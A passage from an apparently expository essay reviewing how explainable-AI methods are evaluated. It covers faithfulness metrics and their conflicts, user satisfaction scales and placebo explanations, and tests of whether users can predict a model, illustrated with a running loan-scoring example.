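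Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that a model can be accurate without using the planted feature. This is the weak point of the test, which assumes that an accurate model must have used it. If the birds with long beaks also had longer tails, a model could get every answer right from the tails alone. An explanation that highlighted the tail would then be faithful but score very badly.

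Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid the problem by taking the right answer from the model's own behaviour. They use an existing collection of artificial birds made of six parts. To find out how much the beak matters to the model, they remove it and record how far the output moves:

importance of a part = output for the whole bird − output without that part

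The collection's training data already includes birds with missing parts, so these pictures resemble what the model was trained on. The model doesn't have to be accurate either, because even a bad model's answers have definite causes. The team tested nine explanation methods on silhouettes of the birds, on time series made by tracing each bird's outline, and on tables of numbers. The table below gives average results, where a similarity of 1 is a perfect match with the known answer. The ranking score measures how well a method separates relevant pixels from irrelevant ones, and a random map would score 0.5.

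| Method | Images: similarity | Images: ranking score | Time series: similarity | Tables: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | not tested |
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | not tested | 0.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 | not tested | 0.64 |
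| T-SHAP (better version) | not tested | not tested | 0.42 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.78 |

No method came close to the truth on images or time series. On images, LIME was worst by one measure and best by the other. It first divides a picture into regions, which makes it good at excluding the background, but it was poor at identifying which part of the bird mattered.

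The gradient's near-perfect result on tables is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient computes nearly the same quantity as the answer key. The answer key defines a feature's importance as the change in output when its value drops by one hundredth of its range, and the gradient is the rate of change for a very small step. Other methods estimate a different quantity, the change in output when the value drops all the way to zero.

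Known-answer tests and deletion tests can contradict each other. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) applied both to artificial time series and found that deletion-type measures often rated explanations as better for one class of outputs when the known answers indicated the opposite. An earlier study, *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), suggests that such measures partly pick up the classifier's own biases. This matters in practice because real data has no answer key and deletion is usually the only test available.

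### Why the measures disagree

Researchers have proposed more than 400 measures for evaluating explanations without people, according to a 2026 review that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite. Faithfulness measures were known to conflict well before that review. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Tomsett and colleagues that several popular ones correlate only weakly, and that the method one measure ranks highest is often ranked lowest by another. Even deletion and insertion favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that a sharply focused map does well at deletion, while a more spread-out map does well at insertion because it adds useful secondary details.

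A small example shows how two reasonable measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose another lender adds up points against each applicant. A past default or a bankruptcy costs 5 points, but having both costs no more than having one, and a low income costs 2. An applicant with all three problems has 7 points. One explanation of the refusal names the default and the other names the low income. We can judge them by two common measures, using points in place of the usual probabilities:

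comprehensiveness = points for the full application − points without the named feature (higher is better)

sufficiency = points for the full application − points with only the named feature (lower is better)

Without the default, the applicant still has 7 points because of the bankruptcy, so the default has a comprehensiveness of 0. Without the low income, the total falls to 5, so low income has a comprehensiveness of 2 and is the better explanation by this measure. The default is better on sufficiency, where lower is better. It gives 5 points on its own, which is 2 short of the full 7, so its sufficiency is 2. Low income alone gives only 2 points, so its sufficiency is 5.

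Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of these measures and a third, called infidelity. If I is a change to the input, φ the attribution and s the model's score, then

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

This measure treats an attribution as a rate per unit. For the original loan model and a debt reduction of 2, the multiplier −3 predicts a difference of −6, which is correct. The contribution of −6, which passed the deletion test, predicts −12 and gets a squared error of 36.

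Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of these measures is the true one. An explanation can be checked for accuracy only if it is read as a specific claim, and a list of important features can be read as several. It could mean that the decision depended on these features, that they were enough to produce it, or that changing them would move the score by a stated amount. The choice between these readings has to be based on how the explanation will be used.

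Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. The official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. Its two example methods for choosing the reasons both compare the applicant with an average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. In the loan example, this supports comparing the applicant with the average customer, which gives contributions of −3 for debt and −2 for income. A notice based on that comparison could list both factors, whereas one based on the comparison with zero would omit income. The guidance leaves some questions open, and Shanklin and colleagues find that parts of a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo still lack a justification.

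I find this more convincing than the view that one measure will eventually prove best, though some of the disagreement is measurement error. Blurring a map, for example, doesn't change what it shows about the model in any way that should improve its score. The measures are no more certain for language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that deletion-type measures can penalise attribution methods unfairly if the methods cause different amounts of text to be lost. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of models' own written accounts also rely on proxies with differing assumptions.

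Explanation methods also disagree about individual predictions, which *XAI-Units* (2025) calls the disagreement problem. For example, the refused applicant's income counts for or against them depending on the comparison. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* reports that even very similar methods produce considerably different counterfactuals. Some of these conflicts disappear once we know which comparison each method uses. The 2026 results suggest that others remain, because every method was far from the measured answer on images.

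### What a high score establishes

A high score is good evidence for a narrow claim, for example that deleting the applicant's debt would change this model's score more than deleting anything else. Broader claims need further tests. RISE had the highest similarity on time series but not on images, so a method's success with one kind of data is a poor guide to its success with another. Because every simplification will fail on some inputs, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, instead of whether it is faithful.

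Most of these tests also use only the model's inputs and outputs. Two programs that always give the same answers would get the same deletion scores, even if they reached those answers by different steps. A developer who needs to know the steps has to examine the model's internals.

A faithfulness score doesn't measure whether an explanation helps anyone, and good results with users don't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. A faithful explanation can also fail to help. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, only some participants could reliably predict an AI's decisions even when the explanations were fully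 correct.

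## Satisfaction: do users find the explanation good?

A faithful explanation can fail to inform its reader, so researchers often ask users what they think of it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, which means a user who misunderstands the system can still be satisfied.

### Rating scales, choices and interviews

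Hoffman and colleagues wrote a short questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which researchers still use, for instance in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026). Users rate how much they agree that an explanation "has sufficient detail", "seems complete", "tells me how to use it" and "is useful to my goals", and that it lets them judge when to trust the system.

To validate the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers which items were worth including. They also checked that answers to the different items were consistent with each other, which shows that the items have something in common but doesn't identify what. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, but with so few people this large difference was only marginally significant. The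 bad explanations were sparse and partly false, so the test shows at most that the scale can detect obvious flaws. The newer *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) distinguished good experiences from poor ones with 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Researchers can also show people two explanations and ask which is better, or interview them. Interviews sometimes change how researchers interpret ratings. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding of an AI system the same before and after seeing explanations of it, but said in interviews that it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much there was to know, so they judged themselves by a higher standard.

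### One opinion under several names

Questionnaires often have separate scales for qualities such as satisfaction, understanding and trust. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) checked whether such scales measure different things. They showed 166 people two explanations of why an AI system had classified a product review as fake or genuine. One highlighted words in the review, and the other was written by ChatGPT. Participants said which was better on six scales, with statements such as "I found the explanation easier to understand" and "The explanation helped me make a better decision."

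The scales did not clearly separate the qualities they were meant to measure (weak discriminant validity). After correcting for measurement error, the correlation was 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability, and 0.96 between trust and decision support. Only mental effort was clearly distinct, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35. Naveed and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good overall impression influences every specific answer.

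The side-by-side comparison may have exaggerated the overlap, because people who strongly preferred one explanation could have favored it on every question. But other studies, in which people rated explanations one at a time, also found overlap. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust were positively correlated with satisfaction.

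Participants preferred the written explanations on all six scales, but these results are closer to two separate findings than six. The decision support score measures only whether people thought they decided better, not whether they did. Naveed and colleagues based the written explanations on signs of fakery that people had mentioned in interviews, not on the classifier's actual logic, so the result is good evidence that people like to hear reasons similar to their own. The study did not test whether the explanations were faithful to the classifier.

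### From satisfaction to quality

The argument that high ratings show a good explanation needs three premises:

1. The purpose of an explanation is to make the user understand.
2. People who have understood feel that they have, and people who have not feel that something is missing.
3. A questionnaire records this feeling and not something else, such as enjoyment or pride in doing well.

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized a similar chain in their model of explanation, in which satisfying explanations help users form an accurate picture of the system, and this picture leads them to trust it appropriately and perform better. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a later version of their work, calls the model deficient as psychology and warns that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is flawed.

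Understanding is a reasonable goal for many explanations, so the argument mostly depends on whether people notice gaps in their understanding and whether questionnaires measure what they notice. If both are true, an explanation with no content should get lower ratings than an informative one.

### Explanations with no content

In 1978 the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. Some people heard a real reason, some heard none, and some heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. When the favour was small, the empty reason worked about as well as the real one. When it was larger, people paid more attention to the reason itself. The psychologists called such empty reasons placebic, after the placebos in medical trials. Their experiment measured whether people stepped aside, not whether they were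 satisfied with the reason.

XAI researchers have since tried placebo explanations on users, with mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews several of these experiments. In a small study by Eiband and colleagues, placebo explanations raised trust in a nutrition app as much as real ones did. Liu found that they raised trust only when people believed a human had written them. Nourani and colleagues found that meaningless heatmaps gave users a different level of confidence from meaningful ones. Perhaps this is because people can see when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a picture but find nothing to object to in an empty sentence.

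Shymanski and colleagues ran two experiments of their own. In the first, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), online workers practised on up to ten chess puzzles and then took a test of five. The puzzles involved forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. When participants made a wrong move in practice, an AI assistant recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation. The second also got a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third got an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. The test had no recommendations or explanations, and the score for each puzzle was

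score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

so that someone who needed two moves and 50 seconds scored 0.1.

The second experiment, with 189 people, was about Social Security, the American public pension. Participants chose the age at which various people should start drawing it to receive the most money. A placebo explanation read, "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." An actionable one added that people who live long should file later because this raises their monthly payments.

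| Explanation | Chess: practice score | Chess: test score | Pensions: average test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | 2.87 years |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 | 2.52 years |

In both tests, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebo group. Its advantage over the group without explanations was not significant in chess, and in the pension test it was significant for the bonuses participants earned but not for their average error. The team also excluded 163 of 371 chess test attempts because it considered them unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, although it removed a similar share from each group.

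Satisfaction did not show the same pattern. In the chess experiment, the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the assistant, or in how much they thought the explanations had helped. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The pension experiment tested directly whether satisfaction was equal, and found that the placebo and actionable groups differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale in their satisfaction with the assistant.

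This is a serious problem for the argument from satisfaction, but the results are narrower than Shymanski and colleagues suggest. Two of the three statements about the assistant concerned enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent." When the pension participants rated whether the explanations helped them understand, the ratings leaned towards the actionable ones, but the study could not establish whether the ratings differed or were equal. The researchers also expected almost any explanation to please people more than none, but neither experiment showed this. They suggest that the chess explanations may have annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

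The pension experiment also suggests that questionnaires may measure more than a feeling of understanding. People who made smaller errors in the test were more satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and thought the explanations more helpful (−0.32). But they filled in the questionnaire after seeing their results, so they may have credited the explanations for their own success.

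A placebo group is therefore a better baseline than a group with no explanation, because it also gets text to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, 128 people reported more understanding and trust when a language model's explanation accompanied a visualisation. The study compared having the explanation with not having it, so an uninformative paragraph might have had some of the same effect.

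### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate their understanding even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, explain them in detail, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Adults judge their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately, as Mills and Keil (2004) note in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*. People can easily tell whether they know the capital of France, but it is harder to tell what a complete explanation of the tides would include.

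Feature attributions could easily create this illusion. The lender in the earlier example deducts 5 points for a past default or a bankruptcy, but no more for both. Shapley values, a common kind of attribution, average the effect of each feature over every order in which one could add them. For an applicant who has had both, the default adds 5 points to the deduction if it comes before the bankruptcy and nothing if it comes after, so each has a Shapley value of 2.5 points. A reader could reasonably think they now know how much a default lowers the score, but it lowers the score of an applicant without a bankruptcy by 5 points.

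*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested for the illusion. In the study, 40 people in moderated sessions and 107 online workers imagined lending money through a website. They saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of default and shading that showed each feature's Shapley value. Participants rated their understanding of the AI lower after the researchers tested how well they understood it.

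The earlier ratings may have been too high, or people may have changed their standard of good understanding as they learned more, as participants in *Better Together?* did. Asking people how much they think there is to know, as *Better Together?* suggests, would help show which happened. Either way, a single rating given straight after an explanation is hard to interpret.

Studies that compared ratings with tests found that people sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated what they had learned from explanations. In the *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people thought a transparent algorithm was easier to understand than Shapley explanations, but did better on the understanding test with Shapley explanations. They also wrongly thought that Shapley explanations told them what to change to get a different result. *Towards Human-centered Explainable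 AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which explanations of a model's inner workings improved people's understanding but not how well they thought they understood. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings tracked people's ability to predict the AI only when the explanations were fully correct.

Chatbots may make the illusion worse. In earlier experiments, searching the internet for explanations widened the gap between how well people thought they could explain something and how they rated the explanation they then produced. The conference poster *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) reports that talking to ChatGPT also magnifies the illusion.

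### Ratings and automated metrics

Automated metrics might be a better choice than such unreliable ratings. Several metrics for counterfactual explanations measure the size of the proposed change. In the original loan example, lowering the debt from 2 to 4/3 changes one feature by 0.67. Raising the income to 2.5 and lowering the debt to 1.6 changes two features by a total of 0.9. The debt-only explanation scores better because it changes fewer features and its total change is smaller. Other metrics measure whether the changed case resembles real data, or whether the explanation alters the features that most influence the model.

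*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares seven standard metrics with people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations. The explanations were for predictions about whether mushrooms are poisonous, how obese people are, and whether patients have heart disease. Each of 167 people rated 12 explanations for understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, and said whether they thought the model's prediction was accurate. A single factor accounted for 74% of the variation in the answers, so the researchers averaged them into one score.

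Across all 85 explanations, six of the seven metrics had almost no correlation with this score. The exception, at 0.31, was the trust score, which measures how much closer the changed case lies to its new category than to any other. The separate datasets gave conflicting results:

- **Mushrooms:** several metrics, including the number and size of the changes, had negative correlations with the ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64.
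- **Obesity:** three metrics, including how many of the model's important features the explanation changed, had positive correlations, from 0.37 to 0.52.
- **Heart disease:** no correlation was significant.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity, but the direction of these preferences is less certain than that. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the researchers do not mention reversing the scores. If they did not reverse them, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred larger changes. They also tested about 126 correlations within the datasets, of which around six would reach significance by chance alone.

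The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from every combination of metrics, mostly without success. This is limited evidence against the metrics, because each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, so the analysis could detect only strong relationships. The explanations also all came from one method and received similar average ratings. Individual raters agreed little with each other, which made those averages noisy, so the small differences between them would be hard to predict even with a good metric.

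Still, if any of these metrics were a close substitute for users' opinions, the study should have shown it, and it didn't. Whether this mismatch discredits a metric depends on what researchers use it for. They often count changed features to show that an explanation is easy to understand, and low understandability ratings are evidence against that. But lay raters can't refute a claim that a changed case resembles real data. The mismatch doesn't discredit the ratings either, since nobody has shown that the metrics measure what users need. Liedeker and colleagues want new metrics that match human perception better, but after the placebo experiments, even a metric that predicted satisfaction perfectly would be of doubtful value.

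### What ratings are good for

Ratings are more useful for finding bad explanations than for confirming good ones. People may be mistaken when they say they understand a system, but they are usually right when they say they cannot follow a heatmap. They are also unlikely to use an explanation they find unclear, even if it is faithful. Sokol and Vogt (2024) warn in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that subjective ratings can be volatile and misleading, but they still consider user studies indispensable for judging whether explanations are informative, acceptable and usable.

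Comments are often more useful than scores. One participant in Naveed and colleagues' study wanted a short note beside the highlighted words to say why they were relevant. From that comment, a designer knows what to fix. A low score alone could mean that the explanation was confusing or unwelcome, or that the screen kept blurring.

Some purposes of explanation are also partly subjective. A lender may owe a refused applicant an explanation as a matter of respect, as well as to help them get a loan next time. The explanation is then partly meant to make applicants feel that the lender took them seriously, and no test on the model can measure whether it does. But a courteous letter saying that the application "did not meet our lending criteria" is a placebo explanation, which might please applicants while hiding the wrong debt figure that led to the refusal. The lender should ask applicants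 how the letter came across and check whether they can use it to find a mistake in their records.

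## Understanding: can the user predict the model?

Finding a mistake in one's records is an ability, so a lender can test whether applicants have it without asking how they feel about the letter. Some researchers define understanding itself in terms of abilities. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a definition by Speith and colleagues, under which a person understands something if they have at least one of the abilities that understanding involves. These range from recognising the thing to designing it. Experiments with AI models have mostly tested whether users can predict the model's output, say how it would change if the input changed, state the rule the model follows, or notice when the model is wrong.

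### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Forward simulation tests whether a user can predict the model's output for a new input. Take the refused applicant again, with an income of 2, a debt of 2, and an attribution of +4 for income, −6 for debt and 0 for age. The user correctly learns from this that debt mattered most, and then has to predict the decision for a new applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3. They might predict another refusal, because debt matters most and this applicant owes more than the last. But the score is 2 × 5 − 3 × 3 = 1, so the lender approves the loan.

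The user knew which feature mattered most in one case but not how the lender weighs debt against income. They could have found out by dividing each contribution by the applicant's figure for that feature, which gives 4 / 2 = 2 for income and −6 / 2 = −3 for debt. But this only works if the model is a weighted sum, and the attribution doesn't show that it is.

Counterfactual simulation alters a case the user has already seen. Suppose the first applicant's debt were 1.5 instead of 2. A user who knows that debt counted against the applicant will rightly expect a higher score. But the score rises only from −2 to −0.5, so the lender still refuses the loan. Knowing the direction of an effect is not enough to predict the decision.

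A badly designed test can make a useless explanation look good. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation, users see an explanation of the same case they have to predict. The loan attribution would reveal the answer, because its three numbers add up to −2. Users can also score well by guessing if one answer is much more common. If the lender refuses nine applicants in ten, always answering "refuse" is right 90% of the time. If a model is usually right, users can also predict it by working out the correct answer themselves, without learning anything about the model.

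### Earlier experiments

The most direct way to explain a simple model is to show people its formula. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tried this in four experiments, where 3,800 online participants used a model to estimate apartment prices in New York. Some participants saw the model's formula, a weighted sum like the lender's, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave almost identical predictions. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

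People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula had all the information they needed, but they did worse than people who saw no formula.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see the formula were better at predicting the model, but they corrected this mistake less than participants who could not see it. When the researchers added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the difference in corrections almost disappeared. The formula had probably distracted participants from noticing how unusual the apartment was.

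In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested explanations of models that are too complex to show as a formula. They had 32 students predict the outputs of two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's output for altered inputs, before and after seeing explanations of its original predictions. The review model was right 81% of the time, so a student could have matched most of its answers by judging the reviews themselves. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions.

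Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped students predict the model. LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum, raised the students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points from an average of 71%. Prototypes, which show a similar example, raised their accuracy in the counterfactual tests by almost 10 points from 63%. An explanation that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings from students but did not clearly improve their predictions.

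The evidence for the two successes is fairly weak, because Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons and about one in 20 would be significant by chance. The evidence that the other methods fail is also weak, because most estimates were uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

One of their examples shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. A method called Anchor explained a model's positive prediction for a review by one word, "bittersweet", whose presence made a positive prediction very likely. Students then had to predict the model's output for a version of the review with "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other words changed. The explanation gave them no information about reviews without "bittersweet".

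Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment on saliency maps. They recruited 1,150 online workers and, after removing careless ones, had about 240 for each of three tasks. Participants saw images with the model's answers, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers for new images without maps. The researchers scored each method by

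utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

so a score above 1 means that the maps helped.

In one task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by whether the background was grass or snow. After three rounds of training, people who had seen GradCAM maps predicted 84% of its answers and people without maps 63%, for a utility of 1.34. Maps helped a little in a task with leaves from two plant families, but not at all with photographs of two kinds of fox. The plain gradient was among the worst methods for the huskies and among the best for the leaves, so no ranking of the methods held across tasks.

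Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which part of an image influenced the model, but not which feature of that part did. If the map highlights a fox's ears, the user still has to work out whether their shape, size or colour mattered. In the husky task, the user only had to notice that the map highlighted snow. This account is plausible, but three tasks are too few to confirm it.

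### Varying how correct an explanation is

Colin and colleagues compared methods that differed in appearance as well as faithfulness, so they could not isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues isolated it by making explanations that differed only in how correct they were.

The researchers showed 200 people graphs of a wandering line. They had added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to each line. The line's random movements created other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not tell by eye which one determined the class. A heatmap over the line showed which part the AI had supposedly used. For one group, the heatmap covered the added peak or valley exactly, apart from some noise. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place.

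Participants practised predicting the AI's answers on 20 graphs, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. The heatmap was visible throughout, but it could not reveal the answer because it showed only where to look. Random guessing would give an accuracy of .50.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the right rule |
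|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. It hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop as large as .10, or two more mistakes in 20. They interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the explanation make little difference.

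However, the data fit a simpler account equally well, in which participants' accuracy falls steadily with the heatmaps' correctness until it reaches the level of guessing. Accuracy fell by similar amounts when correctness went from 100% to 85% (.066) and from 85% to 70% (.081). At 70%, participants were only .044 above chance, so a further drop of .10 would have put them below chance. On either account, heatmaps that were 70% correct were nearly useless for this task.

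The comparison of 85% correct explanations with 100% correct ones was inconclusive. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of .148, about three more mistakes in 20, to a slight gain. Baer and colleagues consider a 15-point difference in correctness plausible between real explanation methods. A developer who picks the more faithful of two good methods therefore cannot tell from this experiment whether users will understand the model better.

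The averages also don't show that some participants learned to predict the AI while others did not. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test graphs right, while many of the others were close to chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who learned, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

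Even fewer people could state the rule. Only 14 of the 51 participants with fully correct heatmaps wrote that the AI used peaks and valleys. Another 31 named something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and 6 named no pattern. Across all groups, 23 people described the heatmap but not the line beneath it. Many participants also overestimated what they had learned. In the group with 55% correct heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than chance.

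This is the best evidence so far that faithfulness affects understanding, but the setting was very artificial. The researchers assigned the AI's answers instead of using a real model. The AI's rule was always the correct way to sort the graphs, so the experiment could not test an accurate explanation of a model that has learned something false. The participants were graduates recruited online who had no knowledge of the subject, whereas a cardiologist reading a real ECG might notice that a highlight was slightly misplaced and look beside it.

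The experiment also covered only one kind of explanation and one kind of error, a shift of the whole highlight. Real methods may scatter their errors instead. An overlap of 85% does not correspond to any particular deletion score, so developers cannot use these percentages as targets for the usual faithfulness metrics. Because every group saw a heatmap, the experiment does not show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

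### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

People can also read an explanation correctly and then conclude too much from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people to judge statements about explanations of models that predicted disease risk. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be perfectly faithful. For each explanation, one statement had a definite answer and the other went beyond what the explanation showed. Participants could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation".

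People were good at reading some of the explanations. For example, 85% correctly judged the statement about a chart showing how the prediction depended on two features. But they rarely recognised when a statement claimed more than the explanation supported. They did best with counterfactual explanations, where 39% answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. People who drew an unsupported conclusion were also more confident than those who correctly answered that they could not tell.

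*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) investigated how people reach such conclusions by interviewing nine people about explanations of an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation lacked the information participants wanted, they usually made an assumption about how it worked and answered anyway. One participant saw that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that the applicant should increase them. In the loan example, the same reasoning would lead the applicant to take on more debt.

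Seven of the nine treated the features in a counterfactual explanation as the most important ones. A refused borrower who learns that a debt below 4/3 would have led to approval could likewise conclude that income mattered less. But the counterfactual gives only one of several changes that would have secured the loan, so it does not show that income mattered less.

More information did not reliably correct these mistakes. When the researchers showed participants three kinds of explanation at once, which together contained all the answers, some people used the additional explanations to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered participants' questions with the appropriate explanation often failed too, because it did not tell them why their original inference was wrong.

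The team then ran an online experiment with 316 people to test a chatbot that did tell them. Each participant saw either a feature attribution or a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied while the others stayed the same. Later, without the chatbot, they answered ten questions about new applicants. They could answer four of the questions from the explanation, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

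| Help before the test | Attributions: recognised "cannot tell" | Curves: recognised "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gave a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The chatbots may have partly just taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often. But people who used the full chatbot also did better on the questions that had answers. With attributions, for example, their accuracy on these was 80%, compared with 68% for people who had only the explanation. Greater caution alone should have lowered it. A remaining weakness is that the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, and no group spent the same time studying explanations without a chatbot.

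Based on these results, Xuan and colleagues recommend that evaluations of explanations include questions whose right answer is "cannot tell". This is a good proposal, since a test without such questions can't distinguish a user who knows the limits of an explanation from one who does not. But researchers should report scores on these questions separately from the rest, because someone who answered "cannot tell" every time in this experiment would have scored 60% overall.

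They also need to specify what users know about the model. Someone who has only the attribution of −6 should answer "cannot tell" when asked whether a higher debt would lower the applicant's score, but someone who also knows that the model is a weighted sum can work out the answer.

### Is predicting a model the same as understanding it?

Colin and colleagues hold that we understand a model's rules if we can use them to predict its output. One objection is that people can predict a model without understanding it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that being able to replicate a process does not necessarily mean understanding it. It cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Similarly, a clerk could apply the lender's formula perfectly without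 knowing why debt counts for more than income.

Users can also predict correctly with the wrong rule. Suppose every applicant in a test has an income of 2. A user who believes that the lender refuses anyone owing 4/3 or more will predict every decision correctly without knowing that income matters. But they will wrongly predict a refusal for the applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3.

In an experiment by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (*Loss in Value*), 69 people predicted the moves of an AI that played an expanded form of noughts and crosses. Some saw a list of the AI's five best options for its previous move. Choosing from the list worked well while the game continued in the same direction. When the game changed course, the list was out of date, and people who had seen it chose moves from it significantly more often than people who had not.

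Baer and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Of the 23 people who predicted the AI well with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the right rule, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. The other 11 may still have understood the AI, since patterns in a wandering line are hard to describe and people can often do things that they cannot put into words. The coding of the answers was also imperfect, since the two coders initially disagreed on 27 of the 200.

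The opposite objection is that people can understand a model without being able to predict it. The developer of a formula with five hundred terms may know exactly how it works but be unable to calculate its output in their head. In other cases, prediction is impossible in principle. If the game-playing AI rates two moves as equally good and picks one at random, someone who understands it perfectly will still predict the wrong move half the time.

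Hamid and colleagues deal with this problem by measuring how wrong a prediction is:

loss in value = AI's rating of the move it chose − AI's rating of the move the user predicted

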